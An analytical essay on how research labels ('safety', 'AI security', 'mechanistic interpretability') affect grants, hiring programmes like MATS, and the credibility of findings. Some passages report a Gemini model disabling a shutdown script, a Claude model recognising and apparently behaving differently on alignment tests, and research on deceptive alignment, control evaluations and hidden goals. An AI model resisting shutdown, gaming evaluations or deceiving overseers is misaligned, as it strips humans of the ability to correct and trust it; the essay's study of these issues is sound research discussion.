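A study of a medical chatbot that confidently states falsehoods would fare differently with each funder. NSF named unjustified confidence in unfamiliar situations as a safety problem. Open Philanthropy would reject the study in its jailbreaks category, though it might fit another. The British assessors would ask how the falsehoods endanger collective security. Eligibility therefore depends on how each funder defines the label, but merely adding the word to a proposal would not satisfy any of them.

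### The same money under two meanings

The American funders in the table were also partners. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for its programme and classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF spoke of "user safety" when it announced the first $10.9 million in awards. The two organisations worried about different harms but agreed on the compulsory sections and the exclusions. These shared rules make "safety" in the NSF programme closer to Star and Griesemer's boundary object than "alignment" is in general conversation.

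At the British fund, a "systemic safety" proposal could also become an alignment proposal with little new work, provided it passed the test of relevance. An applicant asked whether researchers who had failed to win money from two earlier programmes, one of them for systemic safety, could reuse their applications for the Alignment Project. The institute said yes and encouraged them to apply.

Shortlisted applicants then spent about a month refining their proposals with a researcher from the institute. They worked on the scope, methods and budget, so the research could change as well as its description. The institute has not published the first and final versions of these proposals, which would show how much the research and its description each changed.

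### Grants for mechanistic interpretability

Open Philanthropy's call is also relevant to Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that charities' grants drew older researchers to the name "mechanistic interpretability". Seven of the 21 areas came under "model transparency", and several of them, such as finding the features a model represents or building toy models, are standard topics in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* also lists a two-week bootcamp in mechanistic interpretability as an example of a programme the foundation might support.

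An applicant would have needed more than the label to win a grant. The foundation wrote that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability methods outperformed "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It favoured practical applications over other areas of model transparency and required applicants in that area to compare their methods with the best black-box alternatives. It also wanted to move some of the field away from sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for finding features. Conditions like these can change what researchers do, because applicants have to plan comparisons that a paper might otherwise leave out. That effect comes from the conditions attached to the funding and would be the same under another label.

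Public money has also gone to this kind of work under other names. In its 2023 call, NSF asked for methods of "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", which is close to Olah's description of his own research. In 2024 it gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by ROME co-author David Bau to help researchers study the internals of large models. The grant is one of the larger ones in the area, and Bau evidently did not need "mechanistic interpretability" in the project's title to win it.

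The British fund also includes interpretability, again for a practical reason. In *Interpretability*, UK AISI asks for ways to detect deception and hidden abilities. A linguist who wants to know how a model represents grammar would have to connect the work to one of these aims, which might mean designing new experiments or only rewriting the proposal's introduction.

### Britain drops "safety" from a name

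On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", he said in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

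Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee ten days later. He thought the new name better described the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and matched what the public expected of such a body. He said other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and added that the institute could not ignore risks that come from AI models themselves rather than from people who misuse them.

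Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was only partly right when he insisted that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Bias was probably never a large part of the institute's work, but it was officially included. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI, and in early 2024 the institute published results on biased image generators. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new name a significant departure from the original mandate.

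Critics focused on that loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses.

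Dropping "safety" from the institute's name does not seem to have hurt research on misaligned AI. UK AISI opened the Alignment Project five months after the renaming and now puts the fund at over £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers. The fund's growth is weak evidence about the institute's own budget, because other governments, companies and charities also contribute, and the government gave no budget figures when it announced the new name.

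The institute's rules also still used the old word. When applicants asked whether work on image-recognition models qualified, the institute said it did if they could show its relevance to "AI safety". Someone who had dropped the phrase to match the institute's new name would still have had to show that relevance.

Kyle chose the name and the new remit together, so we can't treat the name as the cause of what followed. A minister who wanted less work on bias could have ordered it without renaming the institute. UK AISI attributes the development of its research to changes in AI's abilities and risks and to the priorities of the British government and other countries.

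### The American institute and its partners

The American government began by changing the wording of an agreement. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the US AI Safety Institute, had sent the institute's research partners new terms. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and added the aim of "reducing ideological bias". It had also dropped a request for tools to trace the origin of AI-generated content.

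The earlier agreement had encouraged partners to find and correct discrimination by AI models. The new one changed the vocabulary and also gave partners less reason to do this work, whatever they called it. *Wired* could show what NIST asked for, but not whether any partner stopped a project.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He told the centre to agree on voluntary tests with companies, focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome regulation abroad.

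The institute had already done some of this work under its old name. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart tested an Anthropic model's biological and cyber abilities. Resisting foreign regulation and examining political content in foreign models were new. In its autumn 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the centre measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

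In both countries, tests for weapons and cyberattacks continued under the new name with mostly a change of description, but the governments no longer wanted work on bias against groups of people. Counting how often officials used the word "safety" would not distinguish these two changes, because it would show the same decline for both.

### Alignment research without "safety"

In July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House called for a research programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA, which had given "explainable AI" its name a decade earlier, developed the programme with NSF. DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), describes the programme as national security work and does not use the word "safety".

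Much of what DARPA calls AI control would be familiar to alignment researchers. DARPA defines the term as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is nearly the definition of alignment that Leike, Krueger and their colleagues gave in 2018. One of DARPA's challenges is to contain agents whose learned goals have diverged from their operators' goals, and another is to design tests that a model cannot cheat by recognising them as tests. Evaluators are to look for "deception and goal drift". UK AISI uses "control" more narrowly, for practical measures, such as restricting and monitoring systems, taken because current alignment methods cannot ensure that the systems act safely.

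DARPA has also changed its vocabulary for explanation. It preferred "explainable" in 2016 but now uses "interpretability" for the whole science of making AI systems' behaviour, decisions and effects understandable to people. The term now covers methods that don't involve looking inside a model, and even the evaluation of AI systems that make scientific discoveries. Few people who call their work mechanistic interpretability would consider such evaluation part of their field.

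NSF excluded defence against adversaries from its 2023 programme on "safe learning-enabled systems", but it is now a partner in a programme that makes such defence one of three priorities. The description that made the vision system team's work ineligible under the first label would therefore help it under "national security". The two programmes have different purposes, so NSF did not necessarily change its mind about the research.

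DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information, many from leading universities. DARPA presents this number as proof of demand for AI that is ready for military missions, but it can't show that, because researchers will answer most invitations that might lead to a grant. The responses could be useful evidence if the same laboratories had earlier applied for money under "AI safety", since a reader could then compare the methods in the two sets of documents and see whether only the introduction had changed.

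### Searching grants for words

In all these cases officials defined a subject and then judged proposals against it. In 2025 some American officials instead searched grant descriptions for particular words. Senator Ted Cruz published a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants, worth over $2 billion, that his committee's staff had identified, partly by keyword, as promoting diversity, equity and inclusion or left-wing politics. ProPublica found that the list included a grant for a device to treat severe bleeding, apparently because its description contained the words "victims" and "trauma".

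NSF staff also checked existing grants against a list of words that included "biases", "barriers" and "female", according to the *Washington Post*. On 18 April 2025 the agency announced it would end grants that did not fit its priorities, including some on diversity and on misinformation. It had cancelled more than a thousand by early May. In June a federal judge ordered NSF and other agencies to restore cancelled grants to researchers at the University of California.

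When a search flags the bleeding device because of a word rather than the project's content, that is a label effect in the strict sense. However, the word affected which projects came under suspicion, and not every listed project lost its funding. In most of the cancelled grants, the word accurately described the content. A project to bring more women into engineering uses "female" because women are its subject, and officials who opposed the aim would have objected to any accurate description.

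Such a search would flag far more grants on AI ethics than on AI takeover, because AI ethics researchers write about bias and discrimination, the problems they study. It might also flag an engineer's grant by mistake, since "biases" is the ordinary name for some of the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

Journalists soon found scientists removing risky words from their proposals. The penalty for certain words rose suddenly in 2025 while many research questions stayed the same, which makes that year the closest thing to a natural experiment on research labels. No study appears to have measured how applicants in AI responded.

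Counting words in the summaries of funded projects, which NSF publishes, would not show whether the new rules changed the research or only how it was described. If "fairness" appears in 100 summaries one year and 40 the next, researchers may have renamed 60 projects, abandoned them, or applied as before and been turned down. Telling these apart requires the rejected proposals, or at least successive proposals from the same people. A reader who did not know the dates could then judge whether the methods, data and planned experiments had changed along with the title, or whether fairness researchers had moved to another subject. The rules changed only the description if the work under the new title was the same.

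### "AI security" as a label

The new official vocabulary has given "AI security" more weight, and researchers disagree about what the term covers. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose dividing the two fields by intention, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with the example of sending a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the text, reveals accidental errors in transmission, but an attacker can alter the text and calculate a new checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

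Lin and colleagues argue that clear definitions would help foundations and agencies divide their money between safety and security risks. Open Philanthropy made the same distinction when it stated its preference for safety over security. But by this distinction, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project mostly funds safety, since it supports research on systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend.

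The division between safety and security is also hard to apply when the AI system itself may be the attacker. Open Philanthropy's favourite topics include "control evaluations", in which one team plays a model that secretly tries to sabotage its developers and another team tries to catch it. This is a safety problem because no outsider has attacked the system and its developers did not intend the sabotage. But the methods come largely from security, where engineers assume that an opponent will look for any weakness.

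Gekker, Steratore and colleagues put this kind of work under "security" in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026). They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The resulting agenda covers model theft and cyberattacks, but also AI agents that attack the computers they run on. One of the researchers is Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

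The agenda lists harmonised terminology as a priority area, to help people in the field communicate, but the experts did not consider it one of the ten most important. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. Terminology does seem less urgent than those ten areas. The people who wrote the agenda also have an interest in the field's growth. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could expand its market. Others work for RAND, a research organisation, which had independent reviewers check for this bias.

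"Safety" remained in official use outside Britain and the United States. The Alignment Project's backers include the AI Safety Institutes of Canada and Australia, and Canada's shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre that dropped the word. The word has begun to return in Washington, where members of Congress were discussing a draft called the SAFE AI Act in late 2026. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its title is weak evidence of a change of mind, because sponsors like appealing acronyms. If the draft became law, officials would have to decide what the evaluators should look for, and that decision would matter more to researchers than the bill's name.

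## Labels in hiring and training, 2020 to 2026

Grant reviewers usually read a proposal before deciding whether it counts as safety or alignment, but in training and hiring, a label can sort people before anyone looks at their work. Suppose a linguist has spent five years studying how language models represent grammar, mostly with probes, and calls her work "analysis of neural language models". A student looking for a supervisor in "mechanistic interpretability" will miss her, and a training programme may have no track that clearly fits her. If a company advertises jobs on a mechanistic interpretability team, she may assume it wants somebody else.

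Students can adopt a research label before they choose a supervisor. Saphra and Wiegreffe joke that free pizza is one attraction of mechanistic interpretability, because student societies at many elite universities discuss it and existential risk over meals.

### Ninety academics under the AI brand

The best interview evidence on academic careers concerns a much broader label, "AI" itself. *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) draws on interviews with 90 academics from six university-based research networks that used "AI" to describe their focus. The United States, Britain and Australia each supplied two networks and a third of the interviewees. The interviews ran from May 2022 to March 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period.

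Several interviewees thought the brand brought funding and jobs. One said that every university now had an AI institute and an AI ethics institute. Another said that national funders had been withdrawing from the humanities while AI ethics had become "a legible, valuable topic", so researchers in the humanities were rebranding themselves as AI ethics researchers. A computer scientist described a network with "a curious reluctance to define what AI is", and thought funders risked finding that everybody had been doing AI for the past ten years.

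In *The benefits of being between (many) fields*, a later article based on the same number of interviews, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) describe AI research as a field that moves between disciplines and between universities, companies and governments. They write that recognition as an AI researcher can bring "material and symbolic rewards".

Working between fields also had drawbacks. Many academic jobs were insecure, and interviewees expected to move between universities and industry, so they considered partnerships with companies critical to their careers. Some changed their research to suit companies' interests, while others reframed it to look more relevant. One humanities academic would have looked "more like a traditional humanities scholar" if free to choose, but had built a career that the university would recognise and funders would support. This academic had changed the research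 itself, which goes further than relabelling. Others worried that hype about AI would give companies unrealistic expectations, and that the companies' interest and money would then fade.

All 90 academics already belonged to an AI-branded network. In their 2024 paper, Berman and colleagues did not compare them with similar academics outside it, or count how many gained a post or a grant after changing how they described themselves. The remark about rebranding in the humanities is one academic's view of other people's motives. The interviews show that academics believed the label brought benefits, and that some acted on that belief.

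### MATS and its applicants

MATS, which trains researchers in Berkeley and London, is a main route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. In winter 2023–24 it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and its initials stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". For summer 2026 it planned its largest programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and by then the initials stood for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

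Applicants to MATS for early 2027 chose among seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, founding and field-building, and biosecurity. Those who passed the first stage then applied to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors.

Interpretability has no separate track at MATS and falls under the empirical track, the largest, which MATS defines by its method of running machine-learning experiments. The linguist could therefore apply without deciding whether her work was mechanistic. Neel Nanda's stream is also broader than its subject suggests. Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, accepts projects that only involve reading a model's chain of thought and intervening on it, if that is the right tool for the problem.

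MATS does not require experience in AI safety, but it wants people devoted to alignment, security and governance, "not just a general career in AI". It accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. In an earlier call, MATS described its ideal applicant as someone who knew the field as well as a graduate of one alignment course. Anyone accepted without having taken the course had to complete it before training began, which would have given the whole cohort a common vocabulary.

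An unsigned, apparently internal analysis of MATS's selection data (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round, about 600 reached the mentors and about 120 received offers. A companion page, *Are the composite weights right?*, gives the scoring formula for the empirical track. Language models graded the applications, and research skill made up half of the total score. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant.

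If the linguist's research earned 80 out of 100, it would add 40 points to her total if counted as direct experience, 34 if adjacent and 24 if distant. An applicant with direct experience would get the same 24 points for research graded 48. Labels could easily affect these scores, since a grader might count "mechanistic interpretability" as direct experience and "analysis of neural language models" as adjacent. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened.

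The multipliers are close to optimal according to the analysis, which tested how well they predicted which applicants the mentors would want. But if mentors prefer familiar terms, a formula that favors those terms will pass this test. Mentors' choices are also an imperfect guide to ability. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

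Another page, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, suggests that listing safety activities on an application counted for little. The number of kinds of activity an applicant reported predicted selection barely better than chance. Agreement with MATS about AI risks was a better predictor. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks and compared their rankings with its own. Mentors shortlisted 15.1 percent of the fifth of applicants who agreed most and 3.8 percent of the fifth who agreed least. Applicants who agreed with MATS may also have known the research better, so a shared outlook may not be the cause. The references that helped applicants most were from AI safety organisations, which favours people with contacts in the field.

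MATS has also looked for applicants in the older community, advertising its summer 2026 programme on Corpora, a mailing list for researchers who study language.

### Where MATS alumni went

According to MATS, 75 percent of its pre-2026 participants now work in alignment, transparency and security. In its call for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows and said that about 80 percent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety startups. MATS uses these figures to attract applicants and depends on donors who want more safety researchers, so it has an incentive to count generously.

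MATS followed up with scholars who stayed for an extension in spring 2024 and found that 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17 percent had not found a job by December. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

The unsigned pages include a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, in which 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with giving them professional connections. The written summary ranks skills below credentials and connections, although skills come first in the table. The CV benefit seems to be a label effect, in which employers respond to the programme's name. But employers who trust the name also know that MATS rejected more than nine in ten applicants, so admission gives them real information about the person. The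 survey was voluntary and probably drew the more successful alumni.

### What employers ask for

Recent job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI would let the linguist apply for more posts than the team names suggest. Anthropic tells applicants to its interpretability team that people mean many things by "interpretability" and that its own focus is the mechanistic kind. But for a research post on the team, it asks for a strong scientific record "in any field" and "some work on Interpretability". The linguist meets both conditions if "interpretability" is used in its ordinary sense, though a recruiter who took "mechanistic" strictly might decide that probing does not count.

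In *Researcher, Interpretability jobs in United States*, OpenAI asks for experience in AI safety, mechanistic interpretability or "spiritually related disciplines". Someone who had studied models' internals for years under another name should qualify, but the wording is so loose that whoever reads the application has to decide. OpenAI also wants at least two years of research engineering experience, which could be harder for a linguist to meet than the requirement for a related discipline.

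The alignment posts are open to an even wider range of backgrounds. For research on monitoring models' chains of thought, OpenAI accepts depth in alignment, interpretability, model behaviour, empirical machine learning "or adjacent research". The linguist's own discipline is listed for OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Human-Centered AI*, a post that includes developing and evaluating alignment. The company suggests a background or interest in computational linguistics, cognitive science, human-computer interaction or the social sciences.

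For safety posts, Anthropic and OpenAI both pay more attention to motivation. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research. OpenAI wants people who are enthusiastic about long-term AI safety and have thought deeply about how to achieve it. For its fellowship, Anthropic looks for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks and are excited to move into safety research full-time. A linguist who studies grammar out of curiosity might fail on this point even if she relabeled her work, because her motivation would be the same.

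None of these requirements clearly excludes older academic work because of its name. But companies write job advertisements to attract applicants, and the wording cannot show how recruiters search for candidates or whom they reject after a glance at a CV.

### How many people work in AI safety?

According to the web page *Safety Research & Resources*, about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on governance and policy. The figures cover only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, so they could easily leave out a professor who works on safety in an ordinary computer science department and may include an administrator at a safety nonprofit.

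The same page cites a much wider estimate from 80,000 Hours, which includes researchers at major AI companies and in universities. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked only at AI companies and thought the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

| Who counts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Technical researchers at organisations branded as AI safety | About 600 full-time equivalents |
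| The same, plus governance and policy staff | About 1,100 full-time equivalents |
| Staff focused on safety at AI companies | Perhaps a few hundred people |
| Everyone working on major AI risks, including at AI companies and universities | Several thousand people |

Including governance nearly doubles the first total, and no longer requiring a safety brand at least doubles it again. If the linguist began to describe her research as AI safety, she might enter the last row without changing her work, but she would have to move to an organisation with a safety brand to enter the first.

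Individual jobs can be just as hard to classify. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was helping to start companies meant to improve AI safety.

The estimated growth of 21 percent a year in technical staff is probably too low. The count behind the figure of 1,100 uses each organisation's present staff number for every year since it was founded, which makes the early field look too large. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from its first year.

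### A test with matched CVs

No published study appears to isolate the effect of research labels on hiring in AI. Researchers could test for an effect with matched CVs. Economists use this method to measure discrimination, sending employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In a test of labels, one version of a linguist's CV would describe her work as "mechanistic interpretability of grammatical agreement" and the other as "analysis of grammatical agreement in neural language models". Her university, methods, results and referees would stay the same, and each employer would receive one version at random.

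Sending such CVs to real vacancies would be difficult. If the label raised the interview rate from 15 percent to 20 percent, researchers would need to send about 900 copies of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only a few dozen technical safety organisations exist, and a recruiter would soon look up the publications.

Researchers could instead ask hiring managers and MATS mentors to rate several dozen CVs that the raters know are invented. To give the raters a reason to answer honestly, the researchers would introduce them to real candidates who resemble the ones they rated highly. Only some of the CVs should list the applicant's software tools. If the word "mechanistic" raises ratings only when the tools are missing, the raters are probably using it to guess at skills. If it raises ratings just as much when the tools are listed, they are responding to the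 word itself or to something else they associate with it, such as membership of a community.

MATS could run an easier test on its own records by replacing "analysis of neural language models" with "mechanistic interpretability" in old applications, or the reverse, and having its language models grade them again. If the new wording moved the linguist from "adjacent" to "direct", she would gain six points for the same research.

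A company could study people who never apply for a job because they think it is meant for someone else. It could advertise one job under two titles, "interpretability researcher" and "mechanistic interpretability researcher", assign the titles at random to different job boards, and compare the publications of the people who respond.

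## Wider definitions and the credibility of findings, 2024 to 2026

A label can also affect how much people trust published research. Few readers can repeat a paper's experiments, so most rely partly on the reputation of its field. If people then apply the field's name to other kinds of work, readers may trust a weak result because of stronger ones that share the name. Similarly, one method's failure can make readers distrust everything else with that name.

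Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is open to both errors because the name now covers results that rest on very different evidence. Redwood Research tested its account of the John and Mary sentence by intervening on the model, while a probe by itself involves no intervention. If a company announces that it used MI and found no sign of deception in its new model, it could mean either kind of work.

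### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would now pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and use whatever method worked, starting with the simplest. It would measure progress with "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

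The team said this was not mechanistic interpretability but considered the semantics unimportant. In an appendix, it described "mechanistic" work as using a model's internals and "interpretability" work as aiming at understanding. The team's previous research had fit both descriptions, and it now wanted to do research that fit either.

One example of work that falls under the wider definition is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This research is useful, but it did not examine the model's internals. A reader who knew only that it came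 from a leading mechanistic interpretability team could easily assume that it did.

The DeepMind team's main example did use model internals. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The DeepMind team acknowledged that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it could itself cause the misbehaviour, though the team doubted this. Even if the subtraction worked perfectly, it let the researchers control the model but did not explain how the model decides what to do.

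### The evidence on sparse autoencoders

Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change of direction. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, then approximately reconstructs the activations from them. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

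DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely on reconstructing activations more accurately with fewer features. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests that differed from the training examples. The probes also needed little compute, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched several of the autoencoders' apparent successes with simple alternatives, though it did not rule out other uses. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

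The field could have been overconfident because researchers treated a good score for rebuilding activations as evidence that the features were real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

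DeepMind's team still considers the tools useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. But the linear probe, which outperformed them, came from the older NLP community and does not by itself meet the narrow technical definition of MI.

### What Hendrycks counts as a failure

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had already called for less investment in mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models resemble the weather or the brain, which scientists do not explain molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, they write, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

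Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, and conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability (MI) have been "roughly nonexistent". The list includes saliency maps, which are older than the name "mechanistic interpretability", although Chris Olah coined that name to distance his work from them. It leaves out representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott present it as a promising "top-down" alternative to MI, but it would count as MI under the broad technical definition.

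Some of their evidence holds however broadly the field is defined. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one narrow task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The results on sparse autoencoders also count against the ambitious programme, because many people had hoped these tools would supply the features it needs.

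The article also gives a small example of how distrust of one method can spread to a whole field through the field's name. The newsletter version opens by reporting that Google DeepMind had given mechanistic interpretability lower priority in March 2025. The corresponding sentence on the AI Frontiers website mentions only sparse autoencoders, which matches the team's announcement. A newsletter reader would have thought that a leading laboratory had lost faith in the whole field nine months before its team changed direction.

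### The defence of the ambitious programme

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal that December in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compared pragmatic methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that if researchers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to show warning signs before it fails.

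As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's work with Redwood's study, which involved 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, about 1,660 in all. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, whereas Redwood studied an existing one.

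He also acknowledged that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers use weaker ones. Anyone who uses a stricter test risks publishing results that look no more impressive than earlier work. Even people who accept the narrow definition of MI can therefore mean different things by "we found the circuit", and a reader has to know which test the circuit passed.

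Commenters disagreed about the names as well as the goals. One doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and asked why a more modest aim, such as giving more reliable answers to particular questions, should still be called "ambitious" instead of "pragmatic". On the other side, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that pragmatic work mixes two measures of success, understanding a model and changing its behaviour, so that success in changing the behaviour can easily be mistaken for success in understanding the model.

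### An old promise under a new meaning

By 2026 the meaning of "mech interp" had shifted enough that a forum post explained the change to newcomers reading older texts on AI safety. According to the post, the term had once meant only reverse-engineering but now covered any technique that looks at a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. The original programme was now called "ambitious mech interp", and much of the work now called "mech interp" would once have been called "transparency techniques". The writer thought the change was reasonable and only wanted readers to know about it.

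The post's example is an older claim that MI would let people detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to serve hidden goals. Under the old meaning, this claim depends on researchers first translating a model's whole computation into steps that people understand, which would be a very large achievement. They could then find any step that checks for supervision and changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They could also argue that no such step existed, because they would have accounted for the whole computation.

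"MI detects deception" is a much weaker claim under the new definition of mechanistic interpretability (MI) than under the old one. Suppose researchers instruct a model to tell the truth in some conversations and lie in others, then train a probe to tell the two apart from the model's activations. If the probe is right on 98% of new conversations of the same kind, the claim is true in a sense. But the researchers chose the lies, and a model that misled people for reasons of its own might represent deception differently, so the probe might miss it every time. DeepMind's team similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still fail against strategic deception.

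Researchers have a detector with a known success rate on staged lies. It may well be worth using, but it cannot support the claim that a model contains no hidden goals. A reader who combines the old promise with the new result will wrongly think that researchers have kept the promise.

Old criticism can be misread in the same way. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum dialogue from December 2023, one participant was sceptical of MI, in the sense of "bottom-up or substantial reverse engineering", and said it was not yet useful. If someone reads the remark today without that qualification, the success of probes seems to refute it. But DeepMind's team reached a rather similar view of reverse-engineering two years later.

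### A strict definition and an inclusive history

Restricting which work can be called mechanistic interpretability is one way to stop trust from spreading too far. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the practice of producing explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, describe how causes lead to effects, and can be refuted by evidence.

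They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the model's outputs. It is faithful in their stricter sense to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. For example, one researcher might propose that a small network adds two-digit numbers by adding the units, carrying a one if necessary and then adding the tens. Another might propose that it has memorised a table of all the answers. Both explanations predict every output correctly, but at most one matches the network's intermediate steps. The distinction matters in practice because the two explanations would lead to different expectations about three-digit numbers.

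The definition would exclude the Gemini study, most uses of probes and perhaps some published circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the enterprise depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise to new cases. If Hendrycks is right about complexity, the conjecture is false for large models, and the strict definition describes a field that cannot succeed with them.

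In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a much wider boundary. They write that much earlier research can, in retrospect, count as part of MI's history even though it predates the term. Their examples include Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks learn to represent concepts and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of how a network's internal state changes as it reads a sentence. They also cover the probing studies of the 2010s and list both "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability among six orientations in current research.

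This history credits people whom the popular reading lists left out. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the survey, had documented that neglect with Sarah Wiegreffe. But a definition that distributes credit fairly may be a poor guide to evidence. Hinton's paper belongs in the history of the subject, but including it doesn't help readers judge whether a particular claim about a modern model is sound. Barez and colleagues address this separately by proposing five dimensions for evaluating any MI claim. They also colour their citations to distinguish formally published work from the rest, so that readers don't give a blog post the same standing as a reviewed paper cited beside it. If people used such checks routinely, the breadth of the definition would matter much less.

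### A test for safetywashing

The label "safety" raises a similar problem. The National Science Foundation's 2023 rule against funding safetywashing included no way to measure it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed one, to find out whether tests of AI safety measure anything that ordinary tests of ability do not.

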